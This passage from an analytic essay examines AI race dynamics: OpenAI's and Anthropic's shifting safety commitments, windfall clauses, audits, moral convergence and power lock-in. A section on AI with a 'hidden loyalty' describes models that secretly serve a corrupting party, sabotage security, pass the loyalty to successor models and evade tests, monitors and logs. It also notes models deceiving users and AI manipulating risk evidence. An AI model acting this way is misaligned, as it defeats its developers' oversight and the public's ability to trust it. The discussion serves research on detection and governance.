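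Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool giving them free money to create a startup. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in early 2018.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, so the selection probably flatters the company. The passages that embarrass Altman, Brockman and Sutskever deserve more weight, because a company trying only to look good would have left them out.

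### The charter and what replaced it

In 2018, OpenAI published a charter that defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI declared that its main duty was to humanity, and that it would avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

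In the terms of the race model, OpenAI's charter promises no enmity towards value-aligned rivals. If the leader believed this promise, it could take every precaution without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But the charter names no outsider to decide which projects are value-aligned, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. A company that is level with its rivals can also always deny that one of them will finish first. So the promise was easy to make, and it would be hard to catch OpenAI breaking it.

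In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He adds that OpenAI is a much larger force in the world than it was, and he reserves the company's right to change its principles as long as it explains when, how and why. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

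The new wording may better suit a close race, because stepping aside helps when one project is clearly ahead, while evenly matched projects would all need to slow down together. But OpenAI has replaced a promise that roughly specified when it would apply with an expectation that doesn't, so a rival now has even less to rely on.

OpenAI has repeatedly rewritten its official mission statement, which no longer includes the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The 2024 version cut almost everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Deleting "safely" is weak evidence of a change in conduct, since a company can drop a word and keep the practice. But it does make OpenAI harder to hold accountable, because almost any outcome that isn't a catastrophe could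 count as benefiting humanity.

OpenAI has changed its legal structure as well as its language. It created a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit in 2019 and restructured again in 2025. The Fletcher School puts the restructured company's value at more than $500 billion and cites OpenAI's estimate that the foundation's endowment is about $130 billion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the state had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose. The new structure also makes it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, and doing so would increase the pressure to make money.

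### The lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) summarises both sides' cases. Musk, who had given about $38 million, said that Altman "stole a charity". His lawyers argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had become a shell after 2019, as staff and intellectual property moved into the for-profit arm. They said that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI gave up its commitments to safety and open sourcing and enriched its investors and insiders.

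OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions and that he had supported the for-profit plan himself. They said he was unhappy that OpenAI had succeeded without him and wanted to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI. Altman testified that Musk had at first demanded a 90% stake (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*).

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that the statute of limitations had expired, because Musk had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing and did not decide the accusations themselves. Musk announced an appeal.

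The verdict that the lawsuit was filed too late shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs about Altman's motives or why OpenAI changed, because the filing date is not evidence of either. The case does show how weakly a promise to humanity can be enforced. A donor tried to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose, and after a three-week trial no court had decided whether the company had abandoned it.

Most of the record fits financial pressure at least as well as it fits deception. OpenAI's founders privately discussed needing billions of dollars before they had a product to sell or a public position to defend. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm fourteen months later. But outsiders may be unable to distinguish pressure from deception, because someone who wanted control would also have had reason to argue that OpenAI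 needed money.

The distinction affects how much it matters who runs such a company. If Altman misled people, a more honest chief executive would have produced a different OpenAI. But if the cost of computing power drove the changes, an honest successor who wanted to keep competing would probably have made similar ones.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, has faced the same difficulty. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

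Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, so the results were a weak argument for others to act. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

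Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected competitive pressure, before that pressure had forced it to choose.

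Semafor quotes one executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is how a group in a race reasons, and a group with worse intentions could sincerely say the same about its own interests.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was less firm than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people took the pledge as binding anyway, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

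They were unhappy with the change at first, but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thinks it is more honest to break a commitment openly now than silently later. This openness counts in Anthropic's favour, since a deceptive company could have kept the popular wording and used the footnote, but it doesn't help a rival who had relied on the original promise.

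Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety or delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will seriously try to copy it, though not necessarily by delaying.

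These promises are easier to believe because they require less of Anthropic. In the race model, a leader uses its lead for safety whatever its goals, so the first promise reveals little about Anthropic. The second fits a trust dilemma, in which each group prefers restraint if the others show it. Neither covers a close race against careless rivals, when a promise would be most valuable. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to pausing.

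On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training rather than to release. Delaying training would be the greater sacrifice because it slows the next round of research as well as sales.

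*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the announcement, so the delay may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks. The announcement also came as people who work on AI safety were increasingly criticising the company. A self-serving company might have delayed too, if it expected investors and critics to approve. Suppose 80% of benign companies and 60% of self-serving ones would have delayed. An observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic was benign should then become only 57% confident. However, Anthropic may not have foreseen the rise in its shares, and the delay still gave its rivals six weeks.

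### Promises about money

The earlier example of a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, used a company that valued the donations as highly as its own success. Few companies would. Bova and colleagues therefore add a "donation enmity", w, which runs from 0, if the donations are as good as the company's own success, to 1, if they are as bad as a disaster. When the winner gives away a share τ of its prize, the teams behave as if their enmity were

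**e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw)**

Take a leader with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, and let w be 0.4 for both teams:

| Share given away | Leader's safety | Value of success to the leader | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 87% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The leader does best by giving away 87% of its prize. It would rather keep the money, but the donations calm the follower enough to remove the risk of disaster, and avoiding that risk is worth far more to the leader. The follower's expected payoff also rises, from 0.1 without the clause to 0.59 with it.

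With these numbers, even a selfish leader would benefit from some version of the clause whenever w is below 0.83, so it would sign even if it found the donations nearly as bad as a disaster. Signing is therefore poor evidence that a company is benign. The clause makes the race safer by shrinking the prize, even if everyone still assumes the worst about everyone else.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company risks giving money away alone. They find that companies become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous. Companies that sign early would usually still prefer the clause to no clause after they learn who is ahead.

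The difficulty comes after somebody wins, when the winner has already benefited from the clause and only has to pay. If the follower thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, a promise of half the prize works like a promise of a quarter. In the simple case where w is 0, this lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.27. The model also assumes that the winner can divide its prize, which is true of money, but a group that wanted to rule could give away all its money and still rule.

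### Structures and audits

Brockman and Sutskever's email contains a good test for any check on a powerful group, which is whether the check would work when the group is most tempted to ignore it. Musk had argued that the others' ability to leave was their greatest power. Brockman and Sutskever replied that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so the threat to leave would lose its force.

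Internal structures often fail this test because the people they bind can change them. Anthropic regularly briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust on its models and their risks. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the board can change the safety policy after consulting the trust, without needing its consent. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in less than three years. Some changes strengthened oversight, but the July 2026 version narrowed the group guaranteed to receive fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

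Rivals could trust a promise more if withdrawing it took time. If Anthropic had needed to give a year's notice before dropping its pledge, competitors and governments could have relied on the pledge for that year, and the notice would have warned them that the race was about to speed up. Letting someone outside the company veto the withdrawal would make the promise stronger still. Bonta's office has some power of this kind over OpenAI's charitable assets, although a state official might hesitate to use it against a company that the national government considered vital.

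Audits address another weakness, that outsiders know only what a company tells them. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but object that the company is still "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and decides what to redact. Anthropic must get outside review only when a model is highly capable, for example if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. The reviewers then publish their disagreements and judge whether the redactions were fair, and Anthropic may not stop them from criticising its conduct.

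An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, but not what its leaders would do with a superintelligence, because the leaders may not know themselves. Agreeing to an audit is still evidence about a company's goals if companies with something to hide would be less willing to agree. It stops being evidence when every company has to accept an audit, as under the White House accord, but compulsory audits can catch bad conduct in companies that would never have volunteered.

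### Published principles for the AI itself

A company can also publish the principles it trains its AI to follow, as Anthropic does in a document it calls a constitution. Outsiders can then test whether the AI follows those principles. The principles could also make the company's own goals matter less. If an AI reliably refused to help anyone seize power, including its developers, an executive who wanted power would have to retrain it first, and colleagues might notice.

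This analysis depends on a group's published principles being its real ones. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can inspect its internal workings. The same two factors determine whether anyone could find out that a model was serving someone other than its official principal.

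### AI with a hidden loyalty

An AI with a hidden loyalty would follow its official instructions nearly all the time but secretly serve another person or group when the stakes were high. An employee, a chief executive or a foreign intelligence service might train it to do this. The AI might weaken a security system that its secret master wanted to break into, or pass the same loyalty to the next AI it helped to train.

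In the formula, a hidden loyalty counts as an undetected takeover. Whoever corrupted the AI replaces the group that built it as the controlling group. This isn't a loss of control, because the AI still obeys whoever corrupted it. If A wins the race with such an AI, the value of the outcome depends on the corrupting party's goals, regardless of A's sincerity, sacrifices or public promises.

Companies are planning for this possibility. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should be able to make a strong case that nobody has trained dangerous goals into their models, deliberately or by accident. It also recommends controls on everyone who could modify a model without permission, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, and for training data or methods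 that conflict with its published constitution.

Searching the training records has an advantage over testing the finished model, because whoever plants a loyalty has to alter the training, while the model may show no sign of the loyalty for months. If the model betrays its official principal in one conversation in a million, testers who try 100,000 random conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing a betrayal, and they might not recognise it.

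The studies of favouritism described earlier could rely on behavioural tests because the researchers could guess whom a model might favour. A hidden master could be anyone, and would presumably train the model to behave impartially in obvious tests. Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either, since a monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack even though that model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

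Records also have weaknesses. A chief executive who can order secret training can perhaps also order someone to edit the logs, so an outsider needs to hold a copy. Anthropic warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind its risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. An AI with a hidden loyalty might then be assigned to search the logs for such loyalties. Developers would have to collect trustworthy records and confirm which models have no hidden loyalties before they hand that work over to AI.

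## Whether rival groups would use lasting power differently

If nobody has corrupted the AI and it reliably does what its controlling group wants, a is 1 for both groups, and the difference between A's victory and B's is u_A − u_B. Most of the examples so far have set this difference at 40 points. The real gap could be much smaller, because great wealth and complete security might lead most rulers to behave alike, or much larger, because the winner could pursue its ideals with more resources than anyone has ever had.

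### If rulers repress only because they are afraid

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that repression is only a means of staying in power. He attributes the Chinese government's detention of Uighurs in camps, for example, to a fear that they would revolt. On this view, a ruler whose AI could stop any uprising would have no reason to run such camps.

Abundance would remove another motive, since nobody needs to take from others what an AI can make for everyone. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, a ruler could give everyone twice their present income with 0.2% of total output.

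Alexander concludes that a ruler would need only enough decency to take the AI's advice and not ruin things. People would still argue about who gets the nearest stars or when someone may have children, but Alexander would rather let any of several existing governments or companies settle these disputes than lower humanity's chance of survival. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* similarly argues that most people currently in power would produce very good, though not ideal, outcomes.

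The historical record is less encouraging, because entrenched governments have rarely relaxed their control by choice. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and still punishes dissent severely. Taiwan's rulers ended 38 years of martial law in 1987, but they faced a growing opposition and pressure from abroad. These cases can't settle the question, since opponents could have overthrown any of those rulers. But if rulers usually relax their control because of pressure, a ruler who feels none may never relax it.

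Security would also come gradually. At first, rivals might steal or disable the AI, so the ruler would have good reason to set up mass surveillance and an army of obedient machines. Once the danger had passed, the surveillance and the army would stay in place until somebody decided to shut them down.

Repression could even disappear without anyone becoming free. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) points out that a ruler might be able to design the next generation, whether biological or digital. Subjects designed to be loyal would need no policing. Alexander's prediction about camps would then come true, but few people today would choose such a world.

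Fear explains only some cruelty, since people can also treat the powerless badly without being afraid of them. Humans have nothing to fear from chickens but slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Wealth has not helped the animals either, since factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Abundance might still help, because cheap meat substitutes could eventually end factory farming. If AI systems can have experiences of their own, future rulers might have as much power over them as humans now have over farm animals.

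Some restrictions are also ends in themselves. A government that bans a drug or a religion on moral grounds has no reason to lift the ban once it feels safe. A and B might therefore be equally secure and still govern very differently.

### What rulers would do with the surplus

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines the hope that enormous wealth would make people generous. The hope rests on the idea that people's wants for themselves run out sooner than their wants for others. In symbols, a person's satisfaction is

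**U = f(x) + y**

where x is what the person spends on personal comfort, y is what the person spends on helping others, and f rises more and more slowly as x grows.

Suppose f(x) is 10 times the natural logarithm of x. The tenth unit of comfort is then worth about as much as a unit of y, and each later unit is worth less. Someone with 20 units would spend half of them on others, and someone with 10,000 would spend 99.9%. On this model, even a mildly kind ruler with vast resources would spend nearly all of them on others.

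But y could be anything a person never tires of. Forethought's examples include owning galaxies as collector's items, building ever more shrines to oneself, and having larger art installations than a rival. If y is any of these, then by the same arithmetic it gets 99.9% of the resources.

Today's billionaires are weak evidence that wealth alone doesn't make people generous. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is 6% of the $800 billion a year their wealth would earn at a 5% return. But they reinvest most of their income, so gifts could still make up 20–50% of what they spend, and some may be planning to give later.

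With abundance, basic comforts would be so cheap that both A and B would probably provide them. Nearly everything else would go to whatever each group always wanted more of, so a slight difference in those desires could change how almost all the world's resources are used.

### Whether AI advice would make rulers agree

Rulers with different values might still come to want the same things if they all had excellent advice. This would be a form of moral convergence, in which people with different starting values reach the same view after enough reflection. Under Forethought's stricter definition, people who hold most of the power must come to agree on a view, the view must be correct, and it must motivate them to act.

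The motivation must be to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would keep doing so even after learning that something else was better, doesn't meet this condition. If convergence in this strict sense were likely, even a global dictator might well create a future with most of the value it could have. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

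If two rival groups would eventually reach the same view, it would make no difference which one held lasting power, even if that view were mistaken and the outcome poor either way. But for this to hold, they would have to reach that view before either did something irreversible.

One reason to hope that rival groups would converge is that many moral disputes involve factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which a superintelligent adviser could point out. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 online debate, the AI safety researcher Davidad goes further. He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models stopped merely copying human values and grasped a general concept of goodness, and he expects the classic moral dilemmas to be largely resolved by 2032. If he is right, A's AI and B's AI might give their rulers the same advice.

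Davidad's opponent replies that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. The opponent argues that a real discovery would have brought agreed solutions to whole classes of moral problems, as calculus did for areas and volumes. The opponent also distrusts Davidad's evidence, which comes largely from long conversations with models, because models tend to reflect the person talking to them. Trhlik and colleagues' finding that models' trade-offs shift from task to task also supports the opponent's view. Davidad concedes that models often deceive their users, so a model that understands goodness may not act on it.

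#### Agreement that ends with scarcity

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought doubts that this agreement will last, because these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can support them while having different ultimate goals. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what one wants matters will both support a new hospital.

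Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two groups have to decide what to do next. The first might create beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, while the second might create beings with many satisfied ambitions, and each would see the other's project as a waste.

People also agree partly because disagreeing can hurt them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A ruler whom nobody could punish or refuse to trade with would have much less reason to conform.

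Forethought offers three explanations other than convergence for the spread of democracy and equal rights: the winners of recent history happened to hold these values, the values suit industrial economies, or they make trade and peace easier. If the values spread because they suit industrial economies, they could lose ground once AI does all the work and governments no longer depend on educated workers.

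#### The walkers

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be near each other, whichever way they go. If they each walk 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will separate them. A one-degree difference would put them about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. In this analogy, people agree today because they have hardly begun to reflect.

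If the views of groups A and B each follow a random walk as they reflect, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. Superintelligent advisers could compress millions of years of reflection into a short period, so they might make A and B diverge faster.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. If there are moral truths that reasoning can discover, people might converge on them as mathematicians converge on a proof. Forethought agrees that this would make convergence more likely, but warns that people might find the truth so alien that they would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it.

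If there are no moral truths, agreement would have to come from preferences that humans share, and Forethought thinks these are far too vague to produce it. Even two rulers who both wanted to fill the universe with pleasure would need to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. Whether rival groups would come to agree therefore depends largely on whether moral truths exist, which is an unsolved problem in philosophy.

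#### Rulers who prefer not to reflect

Even a perfect adviser helps only if the ruler is willing to listen. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are wrong. A ruler might use an AI the same way, telling it to reflect deeply on ethics but never to question a certain religion or the nation's greatness.

Even a thoughtful person may not want to follow reflection wherever it leads. Forethought imagines someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of ethical study, the buyer might decide that a partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would skip the present because of what they might one day believe, since they would see that future self as a stranger.

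Ordinary people have to defend their views to others, but MacAskill observes that a dictator would not, and would never have to hear an opposing argument. Two groups with the same AI could therefore use their power very differently if one invited criticism and the other forbade it.

#### An estimate of what the future will achieve

MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it to 5–10% after closer study. These figures are his personal judgements rather than calculations.

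These estimates are also averages. MacAskill's expected value of 7% could mean that nearly every possible ruler would achieve about 7%, in which case it hardly matters who wins. It could also mean that 7 rulers in 100 would achieve nearly everything and the rest almost nothing, in which case it matters enormously.

### Small differences under extreme optimisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, reaches a similar worry by applying to people a standard argument about misaligned AI. According to that argument, human values are fragile. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that has learned every human value except the dislike of boredom might create a future in which people repeat one perfect experience forever.

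The reasoning behind the example is that two similar goals lead to the same actions only when the options are few and familiar. A very powerful agent can choose from far more options, so the best option for one goal may be no better than a random one for the other.

Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. The two groups would support many of the same charities today, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

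If the argument holds, most people are "paperclippers" to one another. The word normally describes an AI that converts everything into something pointless, such as paperclips. B's victory could then be almost as bad, by A's standards, as losing control of AI, even if B consisted of pleasant people who shared most of A's opinions.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and expects that a great many people would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI. If the argument were taken to its limit, people couldn't trust even themselves, because reading a book or falling in love may slightly shift anyone's values. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's objection that a face without a nose no longer looks human, but AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Value may be similarly fragile, ruined by certain errors that people seldom make.

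Nobody has shown which kinds of difference separate real groups. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which could keep their ideals close enough that rival groups would use power in similar ways. Carlsmith replies that this is a convenient assumption until someone provides evidence.

Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from assuming that a single agent controls everything. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws and rivals stop any one of them from remaking the world.

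A commenter on the essay objects that if adding people with different values always made things worse for everyone else, population growth would be a disaster, yet few would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. The objection is convincing where power is widely spread, because people trade with one another, but it is much weaker when one group rules and the others have nothing to bargain with.

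### Trade between people with different values

Forethought considers trade a more realistic route to a good future than convergence. In its simplest example, Bob cares a lot about litter and Annie cares a lot about recycling. They don't have to change each other's minds. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

Much larger bargains may be possible in space. One group might want a happy, free and familiar society in the Milky Way, while another wanted as many flourishing lives as possible and didn't care where. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted. If one group valued happiness and another valued wisdom, they could also share resources by creating beings who were both very happy and very wise. Superintelligent AI might make such agreements easier by finding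 good bargains and making contracts impossible to break.

Suppose that group A values control of the Milky Way at 90 and control of all other galaxies at 10, while group B values them at 10 and 90. If the winner of the race takes everything and each group is equally likely to win, each has an expected value of 50. If they agree beforehand that A will get the Milky Way and B the rest, the division will be the same whoever wins, and each can count on 90.

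Not every pair of groups can gain so much. If both score the Milky Way at 10 and the rest of the universe at 90, every division gives them a total of 100 points, an average of 50 each. Forethought expects this problem whenever both sides want as much of the universe as possible for different and very specific purposes. Groups with similar aims may even have less to trade than groups with different ones. Two people who each want the whole world to worship, but who follow different gods, would find it harder to compromise with each other than with someone who cares mainly about forests.

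Bargaining can also do harm. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob hands over his property. Forethought considers a future in which people devote 1% of all resources to carrying out such threats. This lowers the future's value by only two percentage points if harms and benefits count equally, but makes the future worse than nothing if harms count 100 times as much.

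When one group holds all the power, threats between rivals may stop, but most of the gains from trade disappear. The losers have nothing to offer, so their values count only as much as the winner wants them to. An agreement that the rivals made before the race would protect the losers only if the winner couldn't break it afterwards.

The number of people in the controlling group also matters. Suppose 1% of people hold some important moral view and rulers are a random sample of humanity. A group of five would have about a 5% chance of including someone with that view, and a group of 500 about a 99% chance. That person could bargain with the others. Real rulers aren't a random sample, and people who seize power may be less likely to hold such a view.

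The best time for A and B to make a deal is before either has much to lose by it. Now, a promise of long life and great comfort might persuade many people to give up their claims to distant galaxies. Once they have comfort, those galaxies may be the only thing they still want. People also don't yet know who will win or what they would value after long reflection, which gives them a reason to accept fair terms.

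### How a difference could become permanent

A bad ruler does much less damage if later people can undo it. Suppose the winner's rule has a 1% chance of ending each year, after which history continues in the same way whether A or B had won. Who won would then matter for 100 years on average, a long time to live under a tyrant but short compared with how long civilisation could last.

Lock-in removes that limit. MacAskill adopts a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when its eventual outcome goes from very uncertain to one of a much smaller set of likely outcomes. A feature can be locked in even if change is still possible, as when a ruler could change course but never will.

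AI could help a government preserve its rules in four steps:

1. Train an AI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it.
2. Give it authority over the police and the army, which would also consist of AI systems and robots.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Regularly wake an original copy to check whether the working versions have drifted from their purpose.

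MacAskill compares the fourth step to bringing back the people who wrote a constitution whenever judges disagree about its meaning. Two rival governments could use the same method to enforce a treaty, so lock-in doesn't require a single world ruler.

Other technologies could keep the rulers or their values in place. Even the most secure dictators have eventually died, but medicine or a digital copy of the mind might let a ruler live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also edit their own minds so they could never doubt their religion or party, perhaps because their community expected it as proof of loyalty.

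Such a regime would face fewer shocks. New inventions have often destabilised old governments, but a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would see few new ones. Foreign conquest might end too. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, because an invading force would have to travel for years in plain view. If so, whoever settled a star system first might keep it forever.

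The distribution of wealth could become fixed even without a dictator. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that AI will do all work and give everyone equally good investment advice. Nobody could then get ahead through talent or effort, and every fortune would grow at the same rate, so the rich would keep their share. The argument leaves out taxes, gifts and differences in how much people save, any of which could change the distribution.

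#### From a few years of power to all of them

A ruler doesn't need all these technologies at the start. In MacAskill's example, a world government that is secure for 10 years uses the time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

Suppose the government's chance of losing power is 10% in the first of these periods, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and continues to halve in each later period. Multiplying its chances of surviving each period gives about an 81% chance that it lasts forever. A regime with a constant 1% risk each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. Permanent rule therefore requires the risk to keep falling quickly.

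This is also the easiest part of the idea to doubt, because no government has ever reduced its risks in this way, and many rulers have wrongly expected their order to last. MacAskill answers that past upheaval doesn't rule out later stability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles, and that the usual causes of change, such as death, invention and invasion, could all stop. This would require several technologies that don't exist, and MacAskill isn't confident that they will be developed.

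The plan also requires alignment to last. An AI that enforces a constitution for a million years must interpret it correctly in situations its writers never imagined. Comparing the AI with a stored copy of the original can reveal whether its interpretation has drifted, but it can't correct a mistake the original also made. Present systems are far from this standard, as some models showed when they misread clear evidence during the 2026 hacking incidents.

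*Here Are The Pathways* lists successfully aligning AI to bad values as one route to lasting totalitarian rule. Better alignment therefore makes loss of control less likely, but it also makes lock-in more feasible.

Rulers may not want to make all their decisions permanent. A dictator could give up power or spend a long time reflecting before making such decisions, although MacAskill thinks both become less likely once one person rules. A group with somewhat worse values than its rival could be the better winner in the long run if it let later generations change its decisions.

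*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns against leaving these problems for an aligned superintelligence to solve later. For example, an agreement to share power is feasible only while several groups still have some.

### How the answer depends on the standard

Whether A and B would create very different worlds depends on what counts as a good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy, free to live as they please and safe from war. In this utopia, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. If this is about as good as the future can be, many rulers might achieve it, and Alexander's case for indifference is strong.

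The same world might fall far short of the best achievable future. It would leave other galaxies unused, which someone who values every additional happy life would see as losing nearly everything. It might also allow people to own digital minds that enjoy their work, which could be wrong even if nobody complains. On many moral views, one such serious mistake could outweigh a great deal of success in other respects.

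Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by treating the value of a future as several factors multiplied together. Suppose that A's world scores 0.9 on each of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and the treatment of digital minds, while B's world scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth. Multiplying the scores gives 0.59 for A's world and 0.066 for B's, so A's world is nine times as good. Averaging them would make the two worlds look similar, at 0.9 and 0.74.

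The choice of standard affects how much danger is worth accepting to help the better group win. In the next table, the groups start with even odds, the AI obeys its group with probability 0.9, and a loss of control scores 0. The last column shows how far the probability of obedience could fall before the added danger cancelled the benefit of raising A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The scores are invented, but the second row matches MacAskill's estimate that the future will achieve 5–10% of its potential.

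| Standard | A's world | B's world | Lowest acceptable reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary welfare | 95 | 90 | 89.5% |
| Best achievable future | 10 | 1 | 77% |

A's supporters should accept almost no extra danger to help A win if they judge outcomes by ordinary welfare, but they could accept a good deal of danger if they compare outcomes with the best achievable future, even though both worlds score low by that standard.

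Under that second standard, a gamble that would probably end in extinction can be better than a guaranteed utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble between the best achievable future and human extinction. If a common-sense utopia is worth 5% of the best future, then a 6% chance of the best and a 94% chance of extinction is a better prospect than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They don't conclude that anyone should choose the better prospect, since imposing such a risk on other people could still be wrong. But a reader who finds even the comparison absurd has a reason to score a common-sense utopia much higher, which narrows the gap between A and B.

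Judging groups by the best future each could achieve doesn't always favour the more ambitious one. If group A would settle the galaxies and group B would leave them alone, someone who wants many flourishing lives should prefer A. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters most, or that the stars should be left in their natural state, might prefer B. Both could agree that people on Earth would be equally happy under either group.

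It can also change how bad a loss of control seems. MacAskill notes that an AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. If that civilisation were also worth 1 on the scale in the table, A's supporters would have no reason to prefer B's victory to a loss of control. Judged by ordinary welfare, B's victory would be far better, because people would be alive and happy under B, while a runaway AI might kill them all.

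## How the route to power and the limits on it shape the result

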